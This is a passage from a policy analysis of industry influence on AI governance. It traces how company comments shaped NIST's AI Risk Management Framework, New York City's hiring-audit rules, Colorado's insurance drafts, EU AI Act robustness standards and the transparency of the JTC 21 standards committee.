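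Companies supported NIST's decision to let each organisation set its own risk tolerance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) endorsed it, and CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, wanted the companion guide to be "not unduly prescriptive". NIST had made the decision before they commented, so their comments show only that they agreed with it. Researchers at UC Berkeley, who have different interests, also endorsed the draft's approach to prioritising risks.

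Any influence companies had on NIST's decision to leave out numerical limits would have to have come before the first full draft. They could make their case twice by then, in responses to NIST's first request for information and at a three-day workshop, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) drew on both. Congress had asked for a voluntary framework, and NIST (2021) described it that way in the request. A voluntary framework could still have recommended numerical limits, so Congress's instruction does not fully explain why NIST left them out.

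NIST became firmer about when to stop developing or deploying an AI system. In the initial draft, it wrote that some risks raise the question of whether to build a system. From the second draft onwards, it recommended halting development and deployment in cases such as imminent harm or catastrophic risk. In the final text, however, this recommendation applies to "unacceptable" risk, and NIST usually leaves the organisation to decide what is unacceptable.

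Two late changes gave organisations more freedom over testing:

| Subject | Second draft | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | "All significant risks as determined" | The organisation sets the level of risk management according to its risk tolerance |
| Whom to consult | Experts, users, outsiders and affected communities | The same groups, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" |

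A vendor of hiring software that followed every item in the second draft would have consulted applicants, but version 1.0 lets it decide that its risk tolerance makes this unnecessary. NIST also weakened its endorsement of independent review. It first wrote that such review "improves" testing, then changed this to say that processes for independent review "can improve" testing.

The first change resembles a request from Amazon Web Services, which wanted organisations to work out the "appropriate level of risk management" for each system. The resemblance is looser than in the passage about developers and deployers, and many organisations use such language. Neither Amazon nor Avanade had asked NIST to make consultation optional. Another company may have asked for that change, or NIST itself may have been concerned that a small firm could not consult everyone about every system.

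### How voluntary guidance gains force

These details matter more when the framework becomes part of a legal obligation. A bank can require a software vendor by contract to follow it, and sue if the vendor doesn't. A court deciding whether a company was careless may also treat respected guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though it need not treat compliance as enough to prove the company was careful.

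Legislators and regulators can copy guidance into their own rules or refer to it. NIST's earlier frameworks served as a basis for rules such as New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, according to Faegre Drinker's *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022). The law firm warned clients that the AI framework could also affect legislation.

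Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, included a defence that referred to NIST's framework. To use the defence, a company facing the state's attorney general had to prove that it had found the violation through feedback, testing or an internal review, had corrected it, and had otherwise complied with a recognised framework, such as the latest version of NIST's.

Compliance with NIST's framework is hard to define in such a case. The earlier hiring software, for example, had a 20-point gap between the miss rates for qualified women and men. The framework recommends that the vendor set a risk tolerance, test for bias and document the remaining risk. A vendor that had set its tolerance at a gap of 25 points could do all of this and keep selling the software, unless a discrimination law forbade it. The vendor would then argue that it had followed the framework. The attorney general might reply that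 a tolerance of 25 points was not "reasonable", a word NIST uses but does not define.

If the law had referred to a framework with Amazon's wording on shared responsibility, a model developer could also have cited that wording to shift blame to the employer. Commenting on voluntary guidance is therefore an easy way to influence laws that legislators have not yet written.

A state law that refers to the latest version of NIST's guidance also gives federal officials some control over state law. If NIST removes a recommendation, companies no longer have to follow it to use the state's defence, even though no state legislator voted for the change. Copying the text into the law avoids this, but the copy can become outdated.

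### The 2025 instruction from the White House

NIST is now revising the framework, partly because of a White House instruction unrelated to any comment letter. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) carries a notice about the plan. NIST had planned a formal review, with outside input, by 2028.

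The instruction affects less of version 1.0 than one might expect, because the main text contains neither "misinformation" nor "climate change". It does contain recommendations on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, including one that a diverse team should inform decisions about risk. It also recommends that organisations assess the environmental impact of training AI models, and NIST will have to decide whether that counts as a reference to climate change.

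If the instruction is read literally, the recommendation to test for bias could stay, because it mentions only "fairness and bias". A broader reading might require removing the recommendation, or at least the explanation that fairness includes "concerns for equality and equity". The difference would matter to job applicants, since a company can change who sits on its risk team without changing how its software treats applicants.

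Political direction is a strong rival explanation for any such deletion. If the revised version drops the recommendations on diversity, the Action Plan's published instruction explains the change better than the fact that some companies wanted it. But if NIST also makes independent review optional or removes the statement about shared responsibility, the plan's list of forbidden subjects would not explain those changes. Researchers would then need to look for requests from companies or for other political instructions.

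One heading in the initial draft referred to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. McClean noted that neither recommendation under it supported that focus, and in the second draft NIST changed the heading to refer to "robust stakeholder engagement". This looks like an editorial correction, though someone who knew only about the 2025 instruction might easily mistake it for a political one.

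Politics may also explain why the guidance included some of the language on equity. The Biden administration had made equity a priority across the federal government, and NIST included the subject in its first full draft. Companies' comments changed some of the wording, but NIST may have put equity on the agenda without prompting from companies or civil society groups.

NIST's main AI page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, confirms that the revision is under way but does not announce a draft for comment. If NIST published only the finished version, outsiders could no longer make the comparison that revealed Amazon's influence.

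### Newer work at NIST

Companies can now influence NIST's work on AI through channels other than the framework. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for AI testing. NIST also has projects on AI agents and on preparing first drafts for standards bodies, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure.

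| Work | Who sets the agenda | Who drafts | What NIST publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the framework | The White House for the listed deletions, otherwise NIST | NIST | A notice that the revision is under way |
| Critical infrastructure guidance | NIST | NIST | A concept note |
| CAISI's agreements with developers | CAISI and each developer | CAISI and the developer | Announcements and selected test results |
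| Consultations on AI agents | NIST, including CAISI | NIST writes the questions and concept papers | The questions and papers, and comments on CAISI's request |
| "Zero drafts" | NIST, after public suggestions | NIST first, then a standards body | Outlines and drafts |

Testing agreements give companies their most private form of access to NIST. In August 2024 NIST's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test major new models before and after release. Testers learn things this way that they would not learn from comment letters. But the agreements are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a test can threaten to stop cooperating. Even without such a threat, officials may hesitate to propose a test for fear of losing early access, and the public would not know that CAISI had decided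 against it.

NIST's consultations on agents are more like its early work on the framework. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents, for example against malicious instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads. In a separate concept paper, NIST asked how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. Good answers could influence which dangers NIST later tells companies to test for.

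Under the zero drafts project, which began in 2025, NIST collects suggestions, writes a preliminary standard and offers it to a private standards body as a starting point. Its first subjects included documentation of AI models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems. The project could reduce the advantage of a company that brings its internal policy to a committee as a ready first draft. It also lets people comment without joining a committee or paying to travel to its meetings.

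Once the standards body takes over NIST's draft, the committee can rewrite or reject it under its own rules, possibly in private. A consumer group that persuaded NIST to include a demanding bias test would have to defend the test again in the committee, where a company that opposed it at NIST may have a seat.

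## Whether industry-shaped rules produce weaker tests

Companies can change a rule without making its test easier to pass. One way to check whether they have weakened a test is to look at the five elements of rigour: the metric, the data, the threshold, the tester and the consequence of failure. The table scores New York City's rules on hiring tools, Colorado's rules for life insurers and the AI Act's robustness requirement on these elements, with one point for each element a rule specifies and half a point for each it partly specifies.

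| Rule | Metric | Data | Threshold | Tester | Consequence of a bad result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first draft (September 2022) | Fixed | Open | None | Anyone not involved in using or developing the tool, including employees | None | 1½ |
| New York, final rule (April 2023) | Fixed | Partly fixed | None | Outside auditor | None | 2½ |
| Colorado, draft on testing (September 2023) | Fixed | Fixed | 5 percentage points | The insurer | More testing | 3½ |
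| Colorado, governance rule (November 2023) | Insurer chooses | Insurer chooses | None | The insurer | The insurer records its response | ½ |
| AI Act, Article 15 on robustness | Open | Open | None | Usually the provider | The provider may not sell the system | 1 |

The totals are crude because they give all five elements equal weight. A rule with no threshold, such as the NAIC questionnaire, which has no pass mark, cannot fail anyone, even if its metric is perfect. The scores also leave out how many systems a rule covers, which mattered a great deal in New York.

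### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

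The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In the earlier hiring example, the ratio for women was 0.83. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

This law sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example of an employer that uses a tool to score 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. The employer can publish these figures and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might still sue under other discrimination laws.

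### Two deleted words

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, so the definition of that phrase determines how many employers need an audit. The first draft, in DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), covered a tool if the employer relied on its output alone, gave the output more weight than any other factor, or used it to "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached another way.

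BSA (2022), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Workday, asked DCWP to delete "or modify" from the definition. DCWP's second notice, from December 2022, omitted the words. The department said it had changed the definition after receiving comments, to make sure it was "focused".

The deletion could exempt a lot of software. Suppose a recruiter weights a tool's score at 30%, and a candidate's work history and a phone call at 35% each. A low score moves one candidate from fifth place to twelfth, so she misses a shortlist of ten. The tool modified the recruiter's conclusion without overruling it. The first draft would probably have covered this tool, but the final rule probably does not. An employer that weighted the score at 40% and the other two factors at 30% each would need an audit of the same software.

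BSA made its request before the change and named the exact words, which is good evidence of influence, although other commenters may have asked for the same thing. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts on the law. Those who knew how the city had drafted it said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers had sided with civil society in their own comments on the rules, so they were not neutral, but the successive drafts support their account on this point.

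Civil society groups often asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. DCWP could not remove the phrase, which is in the council's law, but it could have kept its own broader definition.

DCWP widened the final rule's coverage in one respect, by dropping a condition that appeared in both drafts. The drafts counted software as machine learning only if its developers had refined it through cross-validation or with training and testing data, which are standard ways to check a model on examples it has not seen. A vendor that skipped this step could have argued that its tool needed no audit.

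### What companies asked for in the audit

Companies had much less success with the audit itself:

| Request | Made by | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Let employees who did not work on the tool audit it | BSA, Workday, ADP | Refused, although the first draft had allowed it |
| Publish a statement on adverse impact instead of the rates and ratios | BSA, Workday | Refused |
| Drop the combined categories of race and sex | BSA, Workday | Refused |
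| Make test data the default for audits that vendors start | BSA | Refused; test data only if real data are too scarce |
| Require auditors to exercise impartial judgment, not just be "capable of" it | Center for Democracy & Technology | Refused |
| Exempt healthcare employers | NYU Langone Health | Refused |

The most important dispute was over who could serve as an auditor. BSA had praised the first draft for letting companies use their own staff. The second draft barred anyone who worked for the employer or the vendor, or had a financial interest in either. BSA (2023) asked the department to restore the old wording, as did Workday in its *Public Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* (2023). At the public hearing, the payroll company ADP also asked for a return to the first draft, according to DCWP's transcript.

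BSA argued that AI auditing had no agreed standards and no professional body, so companies could shop around for an auditor whose methods they liked. That was a fair description of the market, but an employer's own staff would also have lacked standards and had more reason to be lenient. Workday argued, however, that employers have strong incentives to avoid discrimination because of the legal and reputational risk. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, agreed that auditors needed professional standards, according to DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023).

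The department's refusal suited part of the industry, since audit firms also wanted independent audits, which bring them customers. Civil society got only some of what it asked for. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), a digital rights group, wanted a clear duty on auditors to be impartial, but the final rule still requires only that they be capable of impartiality.

The final test is therefore stricter than the first draft in several ways, even though software companies opposed most of the stricter parts. They succeeded instead in narrowing the definition of the tools that must be tested.

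### How a biased tool can still get a good ratio

Auditors must use data from real applicants unless there are too few for a statistically significant result. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how they access the tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed its applicants were half men and half women.

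The rules also let an auditor combine applicants for different jobs, and even from different employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's own worked example appears to do this. Combining jobs can hide bias in every one of them:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 120 of 200 (60%) | 126 of 300 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Management | 30 of 300 (10%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 0.70 |
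| Both | 150 of 500 (30%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 0.93 |

Women are hired at a lower rate than men for each job, but more of them apply for the job that is easier to get, so the combined ratio looks fine.

The test for tools that score candidates has a different weakness. The first draft compared the groups' average scores. The final rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is above the median. The shares are equal, so the ratio between them is a perfect 1.0. But if the men above the median all score over 90 and the women between 60 and 70, an employer that interviews only the top 50 candidates will see no women. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* records that Holistic AI, an audit company, warned the department that the metric could be misleading when scores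 are unusually distributed.

Small groups make the ratios unreliable. In the "culture fit" example, three of the four Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander men score above the median, which gives the group a ratio of 1.00. If one of the three had scored slightly lower, the ratio would have been 0.67. After comments about sample sizes, DCWP let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

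Some of these flaws benefit vendors. For example, an audit that pools data from many employers costs less than a separate audit for each. But there is no good evidence that companies asked for the flaws, and the 2% rule has a sound statistical reason. Auditors were among those who raised the problem of small samples.

### Few public audits and almost no bad results

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or restaurants.

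An employer without a public audit is not necessarily breaking the law. It may use no automated tool, or it may have decided that its tool does not count. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it is complying, so the researchers coined the term "null compliance". When they asked employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. Gerchick, Metaxa and colleagues (2025) found only 116 public audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024.

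The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, the four-fifths benchmark. Yet auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it.

Employers have a strong reason to hide a bad audit result, because a discrimination case can cost more than the fine for failing to publish, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If 50 of 100 audited tools fell below 0.8, and employers published 48 of the good audits but only two of the bad ones, the public would see a failure rate of 4% rather than 50%.

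BSA warned the department in 2022 that publishing exact ratios could discourage companies from auditing thoroughly. It may have been right about the incentive, but the general statement on adverse impact it proposed instead would also have hidden the size of any disparity at employers that do publish.

### Who checked compliance

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the city department's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. About 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the right office.

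The misdirected calls matter because the department relies on complaints. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that it had received none by September 2024. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied, because a candidate has to know that a tool rejected her, suspect that the law covers it, and reach someone who can take the complaint. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the audit ran from July 2023 to June 2025 and that the city has promised to adopt most of its recommendations.

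### One pair of approval rates under three rules

Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a threshold, which New York lacks. Its September 2023 draft would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare each group's approval rate with that of white applicants. If the gap was statistically significant and reached five percentage points, the insurer would have had to run further tests to find out which data caused it.

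Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply, and the insurer approves 800 in the first and 740 in the second. The approval rates are 80% and 74%, so the ratio is 0.925 and the gap is six percentage points.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Duty to publish, as in New York | The company publishes 0.925 and has nothing more to do |
| Four-fifths benchmark | Passes, and would do so with as few as 640 approvals in the second group |
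| Five-point trigger, as in Colorado's draft | The company has to run further tests |

With groups this large, chance would produce such a gap only about once in 700 samples. If each group had 100 applicants, with 80 and 74 approved, the ratio and the gap would be the same, but the difference would not be statistically significant, so Colorado's draft would have required no further tests. A small insurer could avoid further testing for years with the same approval rates as a large one.

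The five-point trigger is stricter than the four-fifths benchmark only when the higher approval rate is above 25%. The benchmark allows a gap of up to a fifth of that rate, which is five points at 25% and less at lower rates. A gap in percentage points is therefore a poor test for many hiring decisions. In its comments on the New York rules, NYU Langone Health told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, or about 29 for each job. If it hired 3.5% of the men who applied and none of the women, the gap would be 3.5 points, too small to reach the trigger, but the ratio of the two rates would be zero, far below the four-fifths benchmark.

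A company can therefore gain more from the form of a threshold than from its value. For example, an employer with low selection rates might readily accept a seemingly strict limit of two percentage points.

Estimating race from names and addresses also tends to make the gap look smaller. An insurer could reasonably object that such estimates are often wrong, but the mistakes tend to favor the insurer. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group belonged to the other one, the measured approval rates in the example would be 78.8% and 75.2%. The gap would fall from 6 points to 3.6, and the insurer would not have to do further testing.

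The governance rule that took effect in Colorado in November 2023 has no such trigger. Life insurers must describe how they test for unfair discrimination, but they choose the method and do not need an independent audit, as Groves and colleagues note. This difference from the draft does not show that insurers weakened anything, because the rule covers how companies manage their models and the draft covers how they test them. Showing that insurers weakened the testing requirements would take a later version of the draft with a less strict trigger, and a dated request from an insurer for that change.

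### Robustness under the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, which roughly means they should keep working when conditions change. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) find that the article contains no parameters, metrics or acceptable limits. The Act itself acknowledges that benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness are still missing.

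They argue that a test has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. Suppose hiring software picks the better of two candidates 90% of the time, but this falls to 88% if the CVs contain a few typing errors and to 65% if they have two columns. A vendor that tests only for typing errors can call the software robust. The vendor could also leave out tests for candidates who hide keywords in white text to raise their scores.

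The right measure of performance also varies with the use. A filter that protects children from harmful videos should miss very few of those videos, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop may likewise accept some false alarms to catch more thieves. But a false alarm can humiliate an innocent customer, while a child loses little when a harmless video is blocked, so the two systems should have different limits on false alarms.

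The main document on robustness that CEN and CENELEC have adopted from ISO and IEC is a technical report on neural networks. It lists measures such as accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases a system finds) but gives only an overview of the methods. ISO and IEC are working on a further part that should include tests and metrics, but it will also cover only neural networks, and Tamponi and colleagues doubt it will be detailed enough.

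Like Bisconti and Galisai, they would add standards for particular uses to the general ones. A public collection of tests would keep both kinds of standard up to date. Letting providers suggest new methods for the collection would make good use of what companies know, but it would also give a vendor an easy way to promote a test that its own product passes.

Tamponi and colleagues blame the vagueness on the Act's attempt to cover every kind of AI system, not on companies. The members of JTC 21 cannot have caused it, at least in Article 15, because legislators wrote that text. Companies may have lobbied the legislators, but legislators who did not know what limits to set would also be likely to write an article without any.

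### Rival explanations

Immature science explains the robustness rules well. According to Bisconti and Galisai, small changes in the data can cause large drops in an AI system's performance, and it is hard to define a test that independent laboratories can run with similar results. But they say a standard can still require providers to report how much results vary between runs, repeat tests under controlled changes, and release a system in stages if nobody yet knows the right threshold. These requirements would help to meet the Commission's demand for reproducible tests, and immature science will be a weak justification if the final European standards omit them.

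New York's council had little excuse for leaving a threshold out of Local Law 144, because US agencies had used the four-fifths benchmark for more than 40 years when it passed the law. The benchmark is somewhat arbitrary, as Groves and colleagues say, but the council could have required employers to explain or investigate any ratio below it.

A rule may also be vague because it has to cover many uses. If so, narrower rules should be more precise, and to some extent they are. Colorado's draft covered life insurance and gave an exact figure, while Article 15 covers everything from exam grading to medical devices and gives none. Local Law 144 fits this explanation less well. It covers only hiring and promotion, and DCWP specified the calculation in full, yet the law sets no threshold. Narrow scope seems to make a precise test possible without making it likely. European standards for single sectors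 would provide a better comparison, because a wide range of uses could not explain a missing number in them.

The New York rules can be called a compromise, since software companies got a narrower definition and their critics got outside auditors and published ratios. But a compromise can result from industry influence, if companies oppose something sensible until the drafters give them half of what they want. In a January 2023 letter, BSA welcomed the deletion of "or modify" and again asked for in-house auditors, which is weak evidence that the two sides had not accepted a bargain. Records of the department's meetings with companies could show whether officials offered one thing in return for another.

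Limited legal powers explain several weaknesses in New York. The city can regulate local employers, but most vendors are elsewhere. An auditor may therefore need data from a company with no duty to provide it, and several auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors had resisted. The department also had to work within the council's law, which requires an audit but not a good result, so it probably could not have banned tools with low ratios.

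But legal limits do not explain why DCWP deleted "or modify". The city's Law Department had certified that the first draft, which contained those words, served the law's purpose and did not conflict with other rules, so DCWP evidently had the power to keep the broader definition.

The best evidence of poor enforcement comes from the Comptroller. The city and the state examined the same set of reviews under the same law, and the city found one problem while the state found at least 17. The wording of the rule cannot explain that difference. Better enforcement would have exposed more violations without changing the text, but it could not have applied to tools that the definition leaves out.

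It is harder to say how much the narrower definition contributed to the shortage of public audits. Researchers could ask employers that consider themselves exempt how they use their tools, then check whether those uses would require an audit under the first draft and under the final rule. If most of the tools would have needed an audit under the first draft, the two-word deletion that BSA requested contributed heavily to the shortage. If most employers use no score, or only use software to schedule interviews, the deletion made little difference.

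Any industry influence on the missing threshold would have come before DCWP invited comments on the rules, because the council had already passed the law by then. In November 2021 the Center for Democracy & Technology described the bill as "once-promising but deeply flawed", which suggests that earlier versions were stronger. Comparing those versions with what companies told council members would help show whether industry had a stricter test removed or nobody had proposed one.

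## Whether review, funding and disclosure can offset industry's weight

Companies bring more staff to standards work than anyone else, and in JTC 21 they can argue for their positions without the public learning who they are. The European Commission checks drafts before it gives them legal effect, and it pays some consumer, worker, environmental and small-business groups to take part. Critics want the Commission either to make the standards bodies disclose who writes the standards or to draft the most sensitive rules itself.

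### The Commission's check of the drafts

The February 2025 review of JTC 21's drafts was a trial run for the Commission's assessment of the finished standards. Officials used a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed on for the outside consultants who often do such assessments.

Under the checklist the European Commission described to the European Ombudsman, a standard's requirements should be consistent with EU law. The standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably, and it should leave "no room for arbitrary choices". Its tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies.

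A draft that required vendors of hiring software to avoid "unreasonable differences" between groups would fail this check, because two laboratories could find the same ten-point gap in miss rates and disagree about whether it was unreasonable. If the draft instead set a limit of 30 points and specified the test data, both laboratories would pass the software, but they would also pass software with a 29-point gap. The checklist is therefore better at catching vague tests than lenient ones.

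Two of the criteria also conflict when the law is vague. If JTC 21 defined an "acceptable" gap as five points, it would leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it would arguably be interpreting the Act. Letting each vendor choose the limit would avoid that problem but leave the most important choice open. The law sets no number that officials could check either draft against, and the Commission maintains that it can't interfere with technical content that matches the law. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every required step for detecting and addressing bias and "the harm may still be there".

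The officials found faults in the level of detail of the technical requirements, in how the standards fit together, and in their structure and scope. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman lists these faults in one sentence without connecting them to particular drafts. "Level of detail" could mean that a requirement was too loose or too prescriptive, so the list doesn't show whether the faults favoured companies.

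Early review lets officials raise problems while a standard is still being drafted. When the Commission relied on outside consultants, they commonly found problems only after a standard was finished, which led to rejection or another round of revision. Seven officials are now registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is applied. The Commission has also shown that it will refuse a text, by rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the Act's quality management rules.

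But the Commission's threat to refuse a standard weakens as a deadline approaches. Suppose a standard on data quality arrives in October 2027 with a weak bias test. If the Commission refuses it, vendors will have no standard to follow when the rules for hiring software begin to apply in December. Officials may decide that a weak standard is better than none. Parliament or a member state can object after publication, and the Commission can then partly fix the problem by restricting the reference. A restriction could remove the presumption of conformity from the weak clause and leave the rest of the standard in force.

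### Grants for consumers, workers and small firms

The EU gives grants to the four interest groups that its law recognises in standardisation. The grant amounts are yearly averages for all the groups' standards work, of which AI is only a part.

| Organisation | Interest represented | Average grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk and quality management |
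| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group and joins technical discussions |

The grants total about €4.2 million. If a full-time expert costs €200,000 a year, as in the earlier example of a vendor opposing a bias test, they would pay for 21 experts to cover everything from toys to machinery. ETUC's share would pay for fewer than two. The groups also have to coordinate their members and report to the Commission, so the real number would be smaller.

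EU funding has had some effect. In its reply, the European Commission cites its 2025 evaluation of EU standardisation law, which found that the funding mostly offsets these groups' costs and that they take part in more technical work than before. It also found that they still struggle with slow procedures, a lack of standardisation skills, and the way standards bodies are governed.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) call a lack of awareness and knowledge of the system one of the biggest barriers for small firms, civil society and academics, and they support a project to teach standardisation at universities. Training would help, but a consumer group that understands the procedure still has to pay someone to follow it for years. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit participants "even when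 the latter mobilise everything they can".

Grants also can't secure votes. An ANEC expert may persuade a working group to keep a strict bias test but then lose in the national mirror committees, where consumer groups have few people. The funded groups told the Commission's evaluators that fragmented participation at national level reduces their impact in Europe. Paying for one consumer expert in each large country's mirror committee might therefore achieve more than paying for another in JTC 21.

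Leadership posts partly make up for the missing votes. As a convenor, Small Business Standards can stop a large company from treating a small firm's objection as settled. But the group represents businesses, and a small vendor may dislike an expensive bias test as much as a large vendor does. The group receives about 39% of the grant money, which may make the standards fairer to small vendors without helping the applicants their software rejects.

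The inclusiveness group has less power over the text. ETUC and Small Business Standards started it in January 2023, and a few companies attend its monthly meetings alongside civil society groups and the Commission. After its 2025 questionnaire on who takes part in JTC 21, the group proposed several ways to make the committee more inclusive. CEN-CENELEC keeps these proposals on its internal platform, so outside organisations can't see what might make it easier for them to join.

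Public funding could make a group reluctant to criticise the Commission. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published with two other business associations on 3 December, shows little sign of this. The three groups welcomed the aims of the Commission's proposed standardisation law but called for stronger representation of small firms. This is only weak evidence of independence, since a group can ask for a larger role without criticising its funder.

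The NAIC supports some consumer representatives, mainly by paying for their travel to its national meetings. This funding does not cover the weeks it takes to mark up a questionnaire line by line, as the life insurers' association did in December 2025. The NAIC's consumer representatives do have one advantage over ANEC's in that they speak directly to the regulators who decide on the text.

### Names, clients and minutes

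Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to disclose the employers of JTC 21's experts, the clients of its consultants, and the committee's minutes and working documents. The clients' names would show whether consultants from several countries were speaking for the same company. With the minutes and successive drafts, researchers could find out who asked to remove a numerical limit.

The Commission's first objection was that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the minutes with the public, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman's letter opening an inquiry in September 2025. Neither is a good reason to keep the list of employers secret. CEN-CENELEC could name the organisations without naming individuals, and nobody could use such a list as a free substitute for a standard.

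Publishing working drafts could reduce sales of the finished standards, which earn money for CEN-CENELEC's members, because some companies might rely on a late draft instead of buying the standard. Copyright also affects whether drafts can be published, since experts assign CEN-CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions.

Confidentiality also lets participants speak frankly, a benefit the Commission did not emphasise. An engineer may admit in a closed meeting that her company's software performs badly on older applicants, but not if a customer or journalist could read the remark. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct protects this frankness. But publishing a membership list would not reveal who said what, and minutes could record each proposal and the organisation behind it without recording the discussion.

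Insurers' associations argued for their edits in public at the NAIC and kept taking part, so openness does not necessarily drive companies away. But associations did most of the talking, and an individual insurer might have been less willing to discuss its own models' faults in public.

JTC 21 is already more open than most standards committees. In 2024 Hallensleben published an overview of several dozen work items, which he called "highly unusual" for such a committee. The committee also has a website, and ETUC coordinates a public newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can learn from these sources which standards are in progress, but not which company wants which clause.

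In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that someone would first have to assess how disclosing the groups' composition or documents would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. By October it had proposed a new standardisation law. The law would require standards bodies to publish a list of every interested party involved in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ.

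This would meet much of the demand for a list of participants, but listing a consultancy does not reveal who pays it. The law would also have to make consultants declare which clients they attend for. The duty may come too late for many AI standards, because the proposal is not yet law.

The proposal would also let the Commission send requests to standards organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source communities to benefit significantly from the reform. The disclosure duty would also cover the newly designated organisations, because otherwise a company that disliked publicity could press for the work to move to a less open one.

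Another of the proposal's aims may disadvantage small organisations. The Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). A shorter procedure costs everyone less to follow, but it gives a group with one part-time expert less time to find a problem and propose new wording.

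### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. She opened an inquiry on 26 September with 13 questions for the Commission, and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She wrote that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. This supports the critics' view that committees are making decisions about rights, although she did not say that public bodies had to make them instead.

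The Commission's reply relied on its narrow reading of *Public.Resource.Org*. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman praised the detail of the reply but pointed out that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. A court could therefore still decide that question against the Commission.

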